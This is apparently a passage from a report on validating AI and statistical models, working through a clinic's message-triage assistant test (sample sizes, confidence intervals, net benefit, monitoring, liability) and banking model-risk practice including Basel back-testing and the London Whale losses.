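N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (SE² × p)

In the formula, p is the share of cases that are urgent, and SE is the standard error, which is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. The formula for specificity uses the share of routine cases instead of p. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest an interval no wider than 10 percentage points. If the vendor's 95% is right, the clinics would need 1,460 messages, 73 of them urgent, to get an interval of that width.

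That would be enough to describe the assistant but not to judge it fairly against the pass mark. With only 73 urgent messages, the assistant would have to catch 71 to get the lower end of its interval up to 90%. A better way to choose the sample size is to calculate the chance of passing:

| True sensitivity | 300 urgent (6,000 in all) | 400 urgent (8,000 in all) | 720 urgent (14,400 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
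| 95% | 88% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 93% | 38% | 55% | 81% |
| 90% | About 2% | About 2% | About 2% |

The validator believed the vendor's 95% and chose 6,000 messages, which gave the assistant a good chance of passing if the claim was true. If the true figure is 93%, the assistant is more likely to fail than to pass, even though it is better than the clinics require. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, also suggest starting from the developer's reported performance, but in one example they repeat the calculation with a worse figure to be cautious. The clinics' validator should have done the same. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends this kind of calculation so that researchers can plan for a range of possibilities instead of one guess. If the validator had thought 93% and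 95% equally likely, the chance of passing with 300 urgent messages would have been about 63%.

Validating a model that outputs probabilities often requires a larger sample, because the validator has to check those probabilities too. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people who have the outcome and 100 who don't, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, since precision also depends on the model and the patients. They simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, with 100 patients in each, and many of the studies would have made the model look badly calibrated. Among patients whose predicted risk of getting worse was below 5%, the observed risk ranged from zero to about 30%, depending on the sample.

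Their method is to do a separate calculation for each of four measures and use the largest answer. For the covid-19 model, the results were:

- 423 patients to compare the total number of predicted and observed cases;
- 949 for the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious;
- 347 for the AUROC;
- up to 407 for net benefit, which weighs caught cases against false alarms.

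They therefore needed 949 patients, of whom about 408 would get worse. If they expected 5% of patients to have missing data, they would recruit 999.

### The result

The validator runs the frozen version of the assistant on all 6,000 messages, with its filter on:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags the message | 279 | 684 | 963 |
| Assistant does not flag it | 21 | 5,016 | 5,037 |
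| Total | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Lower end required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.0% | 89.5% to 95.4% | 90% |
| Specificity | 88.0% | 87.1% to 88.8% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 26% to 32% | None |

The assistant misses the targets for both sensitivity and specificity. It misses the sensitivity target very narrowly, since 281 catches would have been enough. The same 93% in a larger sample, 372 out of 400, would also have met the target, with the lower end of the interval at 90.1%. The failure on specificity is much clearer, because the whole interval is below 90%. At this rate the nurses would face about 2,280 false alarms a year, more than the 1,900 they had said they could manage.

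The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For a measured proportion p in n cases, with z = 1.96, the two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Many people use the simpler Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it would run from 90.1% to 95.9%, and the assistant would have met the mark for sensitivity. Whittle and colleagues warn that the Wald interval is unreliable in small samples and for proportions close to 0 or 1. They suggest first adding two successes and two failures to the data, which gives a lower end of about 89.4%. They also found that the choice of interval hardly changed the sample size needed for a given width. But meeting the clinics' pass mark depends on the interval's lower end rather than its width, so the choice can decide the result. The validator had specified the Wilson interval in the plan, so nobody could choose an interval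 afterwards to suit the result.

All these formulas treat the 300 urgent messages as independent. If some patients sent several, the true uncertainty is greater, and the FDA warns that ignoring this can make intervals too narrow. One solution is to resample whole patients instead of single messages when calculating the interval.

Running the assistant several times on the same messages can lead to a similar mistake. Repeated runs are useful because a language model's answers can vary, and Cai and colleagues measured this repeatability in their urology test. But running 300 messages three times doesn't produce 900 independent ones. If the validator counted them as 900, the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 93% would have a lower end of 91.1%, and the assistant would appear to meet the mark.

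### Why the validator can't just add more messages

The vendor might ask the validator to label another 2,000 of the 14,000 messages still in reserve, which would bring the number of urgent messages to about 400. If the assistant still caught 93% of them, it would then meet the sensitivity threshold.

Nobody would have asked for more messages if the assistant had narrowly passed, so extending the test only after a failure favours the vendor over patients. Suppose the assistant's true sensitivity is exactly 90%. One test at the 95% level gives it about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the validator adds 100 urgent messages after a failure and tests again, its overall chance of passing rises to nearly 4%. With ten equally spaced looks at the data, it would be nearly 10%, and a validator willing to continue indefinitely would eventually pass it.

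The validator could have planned for a second look at the results, for example by testing at 300 urgent messages and again at 600. A stricter confidence interval of about 97% each time would have kept the overall risk of passing by chance the same, and a sensitivity of 93% at the second look would then have been enough. Without such a plan, the fair course is to run a new, sufficiently large test on fresh messages and report both results.

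Testing the assistant on more messages wouldn't make it pass, because its specificity is too low. Raising the alarm threshold wouldn't help either, because the assistant would then miss too many urgent messages.

### Missing outputs and difficult cases

According to the logs, the filter blocked 12 of the 21 missed messages before they reached the model, and the model misjudged the other nine. The clinics' plan counts the 12 blocked messages as misses, and the patients who sent them would still be waiting until the next day. The vendor might argue that the validator should leave these messages out because the assistant never gave an answer for them. The sensitivity would then be 279 out of 288, or 97%, and the assistant would easily meet that part of the pass mark.

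The FDA describes the same problem with two imaginary phone apps for detecting skin disease. They use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app seems more accurate because many of the photographs it rejects are difficult to diagnose, not poor in quality. The FDA suggests checking how many cases each product rejects, then recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected case wrong.

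Dropping the messages that the nurses disagreed about would have a similar effect. Suppose the assistant caught 229 of the 240 messages that both nurses called urgent, but only 50 of the 60 that the doctor settled. On the first group alone, its sensitivity would be 95%, with a lower end of 92%. This is worth reporting because it shows that about half the misses were messages that experienced nurses also disagreed about. But patients will keep sending ambiguous messages, so the main result has to include them.

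### Subgroups

A good average can hide poor results for some patients. Suppose 60 of the 300 urgent messages came from patients aged 75 or over, and the assistant caught 51 of them, or 85%. It caught 228 of the other 240, or 95%. The interval for the older patients runs from about 74% to 92%, so the assistant may be much worse for them or only slightly worse. The validator should read the nine missed messages for a pattern the vendor could fix, such as older patients tending to mention a serious symptom in the last line of a long message.

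The validator should list the subgroups in the plan, because some may look bad by chance. If the assistant worked equally well for everyone and the validator made 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. A vendor also should not search through the subgroups for one in which the assistant passes. The FDA wants a specific claim about a subgroup to be supported by a large enough sample from that subgroup. For other subgroups, it asks only for reasonable numbers.

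Even 6,000 messages contain very few examples of some emergencies. If eight described a possible stroke and the assistant caught six, the confidence interval would run from about 41% to 93%, which is too wide to be of much use. The clinics care a lot about strokes, so the validator could collect 100 such messages from earlier years and other clinics and test the assistant on them separately. Adding them to the main sample would distort the overall result.

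### Ranking and calibration

So far the analysis has used only the assistant's yes-or-no answers. If the vendor also provides the underlying scores, the validator can check how well the scores rank messages and how well calibrated they are.

Researchers disagree about whether the AUROC is a good measure of ranking when cases are rare. Some think it makes models look too good, and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject that criticism because the AUROC is only meant to measure ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve changes with the share of cases and ignores the non-cases that the model gets right, which for the clinics are the 5,016 messages that nurses needn't rush to read. But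 Van Calster and colleagues also say that no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful.

Their example shows why calibration needs a separate check. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was an excellent 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted. Recalibrating the model made its probabilities more accurate but made several popular measures, including classification accuracy, markedly worse. A validator who relied on classification accuracy would have preferred the original model, even though its probabilities were less accurate.

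The clinics' assistant probably has the opposite problem. If the vendor calibrated its scores on data with 30% urgent messages, they will be too high where only 5% are urgent. Suppose urgent and routine messages otherwise look the same in both places. To correct a score, the validator multiplies its odds by

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.12

A score of 50% has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are about 0.12, a probability of about 11%. The problem wouldn't show up in the AUROC, but a nurse who believed the original score would think a message had an even chance of being urgent when the true chance was about one in nine.

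### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether the clinics would be better off with the assistant. Net benefit combines them, using a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, but not if it was lower. At 20% the odds are one to four, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula is:

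net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true cases flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the total, and t is the threshold, which is 20% for this man.

Suppose a nurse should read a message within the hour if it has at least a 5% chance of being urgent. This makes a miss 19 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent reading. For the assistant:

279/6,000 − 684/6,000 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.0465 − 0.0060 ≈ 0.04

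This is as good as catching about 40 urgent messages in every 1,000 with no false alarms at all. Treating every message as urgent would catch all 50, but with 950 false alarms:

300/6,000 − 5,700/6,000 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

Treating none as urgent also scores zero. At this threshold the assistant is clearly better than either.

However, the clinics worry much more about misses than a 5% threshold implies. When they set their pass mark, they treated a miss as about 171 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent reading, which corresponds to a threshold of just under 0.6%. The validator should therefore also calculate net benefit at that threshold, and include the receptionist who sorts the messages now. Suppose the clinics' records show that the receptionist passed on 255 of the same 300 urgent messages, along with 570 routine ones.

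| | A miss is 19 times as bad | A miss is 171 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.0405 | 0.0458 |
| Receptionist | 0.0375 | 0.0419 |
| Every message urgent | 0 | 0.0444 |
| No message urgent | 0 | 0 |

The assistant has the best result in both columns, but at the clinics' weighting it is barely better than having nurses read everything within the hour. It remains better as long as a miss is less than 239 times as bad as an unnecessary reading (5,016 messages correctly left in the slow queue, divided by 21 misses). If its true sensitivity and specificity were both at the lower ends of their intervals, that limit would fall to about 158, and the clinics would do better to hire the nurses to read everything.

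The assistant failed its test but still has the highest net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues would probably object to the pass mark. They argue that a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in decision theory, because the right balance also depends on specificity and on how common cases are. The clinics did derive their 90% from the harm that errors cause, but that figure applies only to an assistant with a specificity of 90%. Net benefit is better for comparing the options, and the validator should report it. The pass mark is still useful because the clinics wanted to be confident that the assistant was good enough before trusting it with patients. The estimates favour the assistant but aren't precise enough to give them that confidence.

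Researchers often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) note that these curves are now common but that many people still misunderstand them. The clinics' nurses and doctors won't all agree on how bad a miss is, and the clinics could use a decision curve to see whether they would still reach the same decision.

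### Nurses using the assistant

The test on stored messages measured what the assistant flags, but patients benefit only if a nurse then reads the message in time. At the measured rates, the nurses would get about 13 flags each working day, fewer than four of them urgent, so they may start to put off reading flagged messages. If they opened 95% of the flagged urgent messages within the hour, the share of all urgent messages read in time would fall from 93% to about 88%.

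Nurses can correct the assistant's false alarms but not its misses, because nobody looks at the slow queue until the next working day. The assistant's performance on its own therefore matters most for that queue, while the validator also needs to study the nurses when testing how flagged messages are handled. The FDA makes a similar distinction between testing a device by itself and testing the people who use it. In medical imaging, researchers often test the users with a reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the device.

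The clinics could do something similar with a simulated inbox. Each nurse would work through one set of old messages sorted by the assistant and another sorted by the receptionist, with the usual phone calls and interruptions. The validator would randomise which set came first and record how long each urgent message waited. No real patients would be at risk, so the clinics could do this before the vendor has fixed the assistant. But nurses may be more attentive when they know someone is timing them, so the clinics should measure waiting times again if they start using the assistant.

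## Reporting the result and deciding when to test again

The clinics' assistant failed its test, with a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 88.0%. The validator has to report the result so that people who took no part in the test, such as an insurer or another group of clinics, can rely on it. The clinics have to decide what to do next and, if they start using the assistant, when to test it again.

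### What a validation report should contain

| Part | In the clinics' report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The full written claim and pass mark, with the date the clinics fixed them |
| Version | Identifiers for the model, instructions, filter and alarm threshold |
| Data | 6,000 messages drawn at random from one year's 20,000, and how many messages the validator removed and why |
| Method | Who labelled the messages, what they could see, and how the validator calculated the intervals |
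| Results | All four counts, with the rates and their 95% intervals |
| Missing outputs | The 12 urgent messages that the filter blocked, scored as misses |
| Deviations from the plan | Each change with its date and reason, or a statement that there were none |
| Access | What the vendor supplied and what it refused |
| Conflicts of interest | Who chose and paid the validator, its past work for the vendor, and who could edit the report |
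| Conditions of use | Where the finding applies and when it expires |

With all four counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need, including ones the validator didn't choose to highlight.

A diagram that accounts for every case also helps. STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes a template for such a diagram, which *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends for screening tests. The clinics' diagram would show that the filter stopped 12 of the 300 urgent messages, so if the vendor later advertises 97%, readers can see that the figure excludes those 12.

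Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to separate the tests they planned from anything they explored afterwards. If the validator noticed only while reading the misses that the assistant overlooks symptoms at the end of long messages, the vendor should investigate, but nobody has tested that pattern yet.

The clinics can't publish their patients' messages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. An outside doctor could be that third party for the clinics and check a sample of the labels. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends stating where readers can find the current version of a report, which would make it harder for a vendor to keep circulating a flattering draft.

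California has put some of these requirements into law. Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law must register from 2029. They will have to report anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, along with any important gaps in their evidence or access, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The law probably wouldn't cover a performance test that the clinics commission for their own purposes, but the clinics could put the same terms in the validator's contract.

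### The verdict

The validator can reach one of four verdicts:

- Fit: the evidence meets the acceptance criterion for the stated use.
- Fit with conditions: it meets the criterion within limits that the user can enforce.
- Not fit: the system falls short of the criterion.
- Not determinable: the validator had too little evidence or access to tell.

On sensitivity alone, the verdict would be "not determinable", because the true figure could be above or below 90%. But the specificity is clearly too low, so the assistant is not fit for the stated use.

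The vendor would probably prefer "fit with conditions", and might propose sending every blocked message to a nurse. That would turn 12 misses into catches and raise the sensitivity to 97%, but would not reduce the false alarms. The vendor might also propose using the assistant only for patients under 75, for whom the lower end of the interval for sensitivity is about 91%. But the vendor would have picked this group after seeing the results, and nobody has shown that the specificity is good enough in this group.

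The clinics may still think the assistant is worth having, since it did better than the receptionist. Kalkar and colleagues describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. If the clinics can now afford enough nurses to handle 2,280 false alarms a year, they can relax the specificity requirement for the next test and record why, but they shouldn't ask the validator to change the result of this one.

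A vendor that expects to fail has a reason to withhold information if that will keep the validator from reaching a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid outcome. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data, which impeded their audits. The clinics should treat "not determinable" as a reason not to start using a product.

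For each serious fault, the validator should also describe what evidence would show that the vendor has fixed it. The vendor can use the 21 missed messages to make repairs, but they are then no longer suitable for the final test. If the repairs raised the true sensitivity to 97% and the specificity to 92%, the assistant would almost certainly pass a test on 6,000 new messages. If the vendor fixed only the false alarms, the clinics would need the larger test, with about 700 urgent messages, to give the assistant a good chance of passing.

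### Judging someone else's report

Another group of clinics may receive a validation report from the vendor and have to decide whether to trust it. They could work through it in this order:

1. Before looking at the results, write down your own patients, users and setting, and compare them with those in the report.
2. Match the version and settings in the report with those in your contract.
3. Rebuild the table of four counts and check that the totals agree with the number of cases at the start.
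4. Compare the reported measures with the dated plan. If there was no plan, assume that someone may have chosen the measures afterwards.
5. Find out who labelled the cases, whether they saw the model's output, and who paid for the work.
6. Recalculate the share of correct flags for your own mix of cases.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong population | 30% of the test messages were urgent, but only 5% of yours are |
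| Untested version | The report gives only a product name, or a test date before the latest update |
| Selective metrics | The report gives accuracy or AUROC but not the number of missed cases |
| Missing cases dropped | The methods describe 300 urgent messages, but the sensitivity is 279 out of 288 |

Medical researchers have a more formal checklist, PROBAST+AI. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, it has 18 questions on how researchers evaluated a model, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. An answer of "no" or "probably no" indicates a high risk of bias in that area. Three further items cover whether the study, even if sound, applies to the reader's question.

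A poor report doesn't prove that the test was poor. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many studies hadn't reported details such as calibration and thresholds, so the ratings would mostly have reflected missing information rather than demonstrated bias. A buyer can ask the vendor for the missing information, and should be wary if the vendor won't supply it.

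A report's summary can disagree with its tables, so the two are worth comparing. *Artificial intelligence-driven prediction of COVID-19-related hospitalization and death* states that every model it reviewed had either a high risk of bias or serious applicability problems, but in its table one model has good marks in every area and an unclear overall risk of bias.

### What should trigger a new validation

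A validation applies to one version in one setting. The clinics should reconsider it when:

- the vendor changes the assistant, or the AI company changes the underlying model (leading developers average about two months between releases, according to Kalkar and colleagues);
- someone alters a safety control, such as the filter;
- new people use the assistant, for example if another clinic joins or receptionists take over the list from nurses;
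- the messages change, perhaps because of a new web form or because patients have started writing with chatbots;
- doctors revise their view of what counts as urgent, which changes the right answers even if the assistant stays the same;
- monitoring or a serious incident suggests that performance has fallen;
- the validation reaches its expiry date.

Medical regulators can authorise some changes in advance, and banks monitor their models between validations. The clinics have to write their own rules into the contract. They should require notice of every update, but a vendor may not know when its supplier has changed something. The clinics could catch unannounced updates by running the same 100 invented messages through the assistant every week and checking its answers for unusual changes.

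Not every update needs a full validation. The validator can run the old and new versions on the same stored messages and compare the results, but should first run the old version twice to see how often its results change between runs. Suppose that among 300 urgent messages, the new version misses 15 that the old one caught and catches five that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If each version were tested on a different set of 300 urgent messages, the same fall in the share caught, from 93% to about 90%, could easily be due to chance.

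### The limits of monthly checks

Suppose the vendor fixes only the false alarms, bringing the specificity to 92%, and the assistant passes the larger test with its sensitivity still at 93%. The clinics start using it. Each month a nurse labels a random sample that includes 25 urgent messages, and the clinics investigate if the assistant missed four or more of them. If m is the true miss rate, the chance of exactly k misses among n urgent messages is

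n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × m^k × (1 − m)^(n − k)

The chance of an alarm is one minus the chances of zero, one, two and three misses. If the sensitivity then falls to 85%, the miss rate rises from 7% to 15%, and different rules would perform like this:

| Rule | Alarm while sensitivity is 93% | Alarm after it falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 urgent messages, alarm at 4 misses | 9% | 53% |
| 25 urgent messages, alarm at 5 misses | 3% | 32% |
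| 75 urgent messages, alarm at 9 misses | 8% | 81% |

With the first rule, the clinics would have about one false alarm a year. After a real fall, they would have almost a 50% chance of getting no alarm in the first month and about a 10% chance of getting none in the first three months. They receive about 83 urgent messages a month, so each month of delay means about seven extra misses. Waiting for five misses would reduce false alarms but make real falls harder to detect.

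The clinics could pool three months of checks to reach 75 urgent messages. They would then have a false alarm in 8% of quarters, compared with 26% if they applied the first rule every month. But they might wait three months for a warning, and if the sensitivity fell halfway through, the better results from earlier weeks would partly hide the drop. A rolling total, updated each month, would shorten the wait, but earlier results would still partly hide a drop.

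To get 75 urgent messages in a single month, a nurse would have to label about 1,500 of the 1,667 that arrive. At 30 seconds each, this would take over 12 hours, compared with about four hours for the smaller sample. A quicker option is to have nurses mark any urgent message they find when they open the slow queue the next working day. Their marks can serve as an early warning, but they can't replace the blind sample because these nurses know what the assistant decided.

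Hospital records could reveal misses that the nurses overlooked, but the records arrive late and can mislead. If a nurse reads a flagged message promptly and gets the patient treated, the patient may never need to be admitted, and the flag will look like a false alarm.

Counting flags is quick and requires no labels, but the count would hardly change if sensitivity fell to 85%. The assistant would flag about 204 messages a month, a number that could easily vary by 25 in either direction by chance, and the fall in sensitivity would remove only about seven of them.

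### Responsibility after the validator has signed

Even if a validator signs a report with the verdict "fit", the clinics still have to keep the assistant within its conditions of use, employ enough nurses to read the flags, investigate alarms, and stop using it if necessary. If they let it sort messages about children, which the written claim excludes, the report is no evidence that this was reasonable. Laws on the user's own conduct also still apply. For example, DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law* explains that employers in the state can't escape a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated hiring tool.

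A missed emergency doesn't by itself show that the validator did anything wrong, since even an assistant that passes will miss some. The validator would be much easier to blame if it left the blocked messages out of the calculation without disclosing it.

European courts have disagreed about whether the German certifier TÜV Rheinland should pay damages over breast implants made with substandard silicone. It was the notified body for PIP, the French manufacturer. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice left much of the question of the certifier's liability to national courts, which apply different rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, by the certifier's own count in TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). But in 2021 a French appeals court ordered it to pay damages to more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants*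 (2021) reports that the judges thought TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had not bought enough approved gel for the number of implants it made. Other French appeals courts reached very different decisions that year, and the dispute went to the country's Supreme Court, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

American lawmakers have been considering how much legal protection verification should give. An early version of California's bill on verification organisations would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this presumption before passing the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A federal discussion draft would make the verifiers themselves immune from claims over losses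 from a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Kalkar and colleagues note an exception for wilful misconduct.

Connecticut's pilot, which starts in July 2027, gives companies narrower protection. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets a company use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the verification covered that harm. The company can't use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the protection if it misled the verifier, acted recklessly or failed to make a required correction. The state can remove a verifier from the pilot if a serious weakness in the verifier's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm the programme was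 meant to prevent.

Some scholars of financial auditing favour strict liability, under which a certifier would pay for a bad certificate even if it had not been careless. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues that this would suit AI poorly and prefers accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods. Reputation may not be enough to keep validators honest. Langenbucher notes critics' objection that the market often can't tell when a certifier has failed. In the clinics' case, outsiders would rarely learn of a message that sat too long in the slow queue.

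The clinics should therefore check the validator's contract before relying on the validator's signature. If the contract limits damages to the validator's $30,000 fee, the clinics could recover no more than that under it, even if the validator's careless work contributed to a patient's death.

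## Practice in banking

The clinics had to write their own rules for testing their assistant, but American banks have had official guidance on validation for decades. In 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that focused on model validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, went much further and still shapes how banks work. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2.

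Banks usually validate their own models. A lending department, for example, owns its credit model and is responsible for how well it performs, while a separate team in the same bank validates it. The bank may hire an outside firm for some of the validation.

### Effective challenge without a third party

Neither version of the guidance requires validation by a third party. The agencies ask for effective challenge, which they said in 2011 depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator with the right incentives has no stake in whether the model passes. Separate reporting lines help, as does pay based on the quality of the review. A competent validator knows both the mathematics and the line of business. An influential one can take a problem to somebody senior enough to stop the bank from using the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which a bank had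 changed a model because of a validation, which are better evidence of effective challenge than an organisation chart.

An outside firm may have the right incentives and competence but little influence, because it delivers its report and leaves. It also needs time to learn the bank's data and systems. The agencies accepted in 2011 that outsiders could add knowledge and another level of challenge, but told banks to weigh these benefits against the cost. Even a bank that hires outsiders needs an employee who can understand their results and make sure somebody fixes the problems.

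The people who use a model can also challenge it, but the agencies warned that users rarely object to results that benefit them. For example, a trader may complain when a model overstates a risk but not when it understates one.

The agencies reasoned in 2011 that the bank as a whole bears the risk of a bad model and should therefore want an objective assessment. This is a good argument for relying on internal validators when the bank would lose the money, but it is weaker when other people bear much of the harm, such as taxpayers who rescue a failed bank or a shopkeeper wrongly denied a loan because of a model. Government examiners provide some outside scrutiny, but they mostly look at how a bank manages its models and don't repeat the validations.

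### What bank validators examine

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the chance that a small business will default on a loan within two years. Under both versions of the guidance, validation has three parts: conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. If the developers used only loans from years of low interest rates, the model may fail when rates rise. Validators can also change the inputs slightly and see how the output changes. If a business's estimated risk jumps from 4% to 9% because its monthly revenue fell by one dollar, something is wrong with the model.

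During monitoring, they check that the data still arrive correctly and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They may also compare the model's estimates with a credit bureau's. Agreement is mildly reassuring, but both sets of estimates could contain the same error. The 2011 guidance also told banks to study overrides, the cases in which staff overrule a model. If loan officers approve 200 businesses that the model would have rejected, and these default no more often than other borrowers, the model is probably too strict.

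Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 4,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3%, the bank should expect about 120 defaults. If 180 default, chance is a very unlikely explanation, provided the defaults are independent. In a recession they aren't, so the validators must find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

The bank has to wait two years for a full answer. In the meantime it can watch for early signs, such as payments missed in the first three months, but the agencies stressed in 2011 that these don't replace the full comparison. The bank also never learns whether the businesses it refused would have repaid. The clinics would have had the same problem if they had labelled only the messages their assistant flagged.

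If the developers revise the model, the validators can run both the old and new versions and compare their predictions with the actual defaults. The 2011 guidance called this parallel outcomes analysis. If the new version does no better, the developers probably need to revise it further.

### The Basel back-test

Trading desks see their profits and losses every day. A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only a small share of days. If a desk's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, and each such day is called an exception.

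The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has supervisors count the exceptions over 250 days, about a year of trading. The committee calls this comparison of forecasts with later profits and losses back-testing in documents published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions. If the exceptions are independent, the formula that the clinics used for their monthly checks gives the chance of any number of them, with n = 250 and m = 1%. The chance of exactly five is 6.7%, as in the BIS table.

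The committee sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, where the result itself suggests no problem. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (often called yellow), where the result raises questions but isn't conclusive. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the committee presumes that the model almost certainly has a problem. More exceptions can also increase the capital the bank must hold.

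The table shows how often models of different quality would fall in each zone. Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the VaR.

| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A bank with a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions, so it would leave the green zone about once in nine years. A model with 97% coverage produces three times as many exceptions as the bank claims, yet it has a 12.8% chance of staying green, and a model with 98% coverage has a 44% chance. Staying green is therefore only weak evidence that a model is correct, although a red result is strong evidence that it is wrong.

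A longer test would separate good models from bad ones much better. Over 1,000 days, a correct model would have about an 8% chance of 15 or more exceptions, and a model with 97% coverage would have less than a 0.1% chance of having fewer than 15. But the test would take four years, during which the bank might be relying on a bad model and markets could change completely.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size and timing. A loss of $11 million counts the same as one of $500 million. Five exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly to a turbulent market, while five spread over a year may be bad luck. In 2011 the agencies told banks to look for such clusters and to test other points in the distribution of losses.

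The back-test's big advantage over the clinics' test is that nobody has to judge the right answer, because the bank's accounts supply it. This works only if the accounts are right. When few people trade an asset, traders may have to estimate its value themselves, and they can choose an estimate that hides a loss.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will pay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office made the trades in London, and they were so large that other traders called the person behind them the "London Whale". A US Senate subcommittee investigated and published its findings in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

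In January 2012 the growing portfolio helped push the whole bank's VaR above its limit for several days. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new VaR model that the office had been developing. The office's VaR immediately fell by about half, from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were no safer. The breach ended, and the traders kept adding to their positions. As losses grew, the traders also valued the portfolio more favourably than the bank's usual practice allowed.

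JPMorgan's separate Model Review Group approved the new model even though the investment office still had to fix some problems with it. The office never finished fixing them. The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the office had pressed the group to hurry. The reviewers required only limited back-testing and didn't analyse the results well enough.

Staff ran the model through a chain of spreadsheets, copying data from one to the next by hand. One spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct answer would be 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9%. The bank's investigators thought this error had probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the VaR. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and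 corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The bank adopted the model nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. The reviewers were separate from the developers, as the guidance recommended, but they did not hold up a model that the investment office badly wanted. The 250-day count would have come too late to help. Comparing both models with the portfolio's recent losses would have been quicker, and a risk figure that halved without any reduction in the positions should have prompted that comparison. The Senate subcommittee also blamed the OCC, which had received reports of the breaches and the new model but had not followed up.

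### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods, and not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
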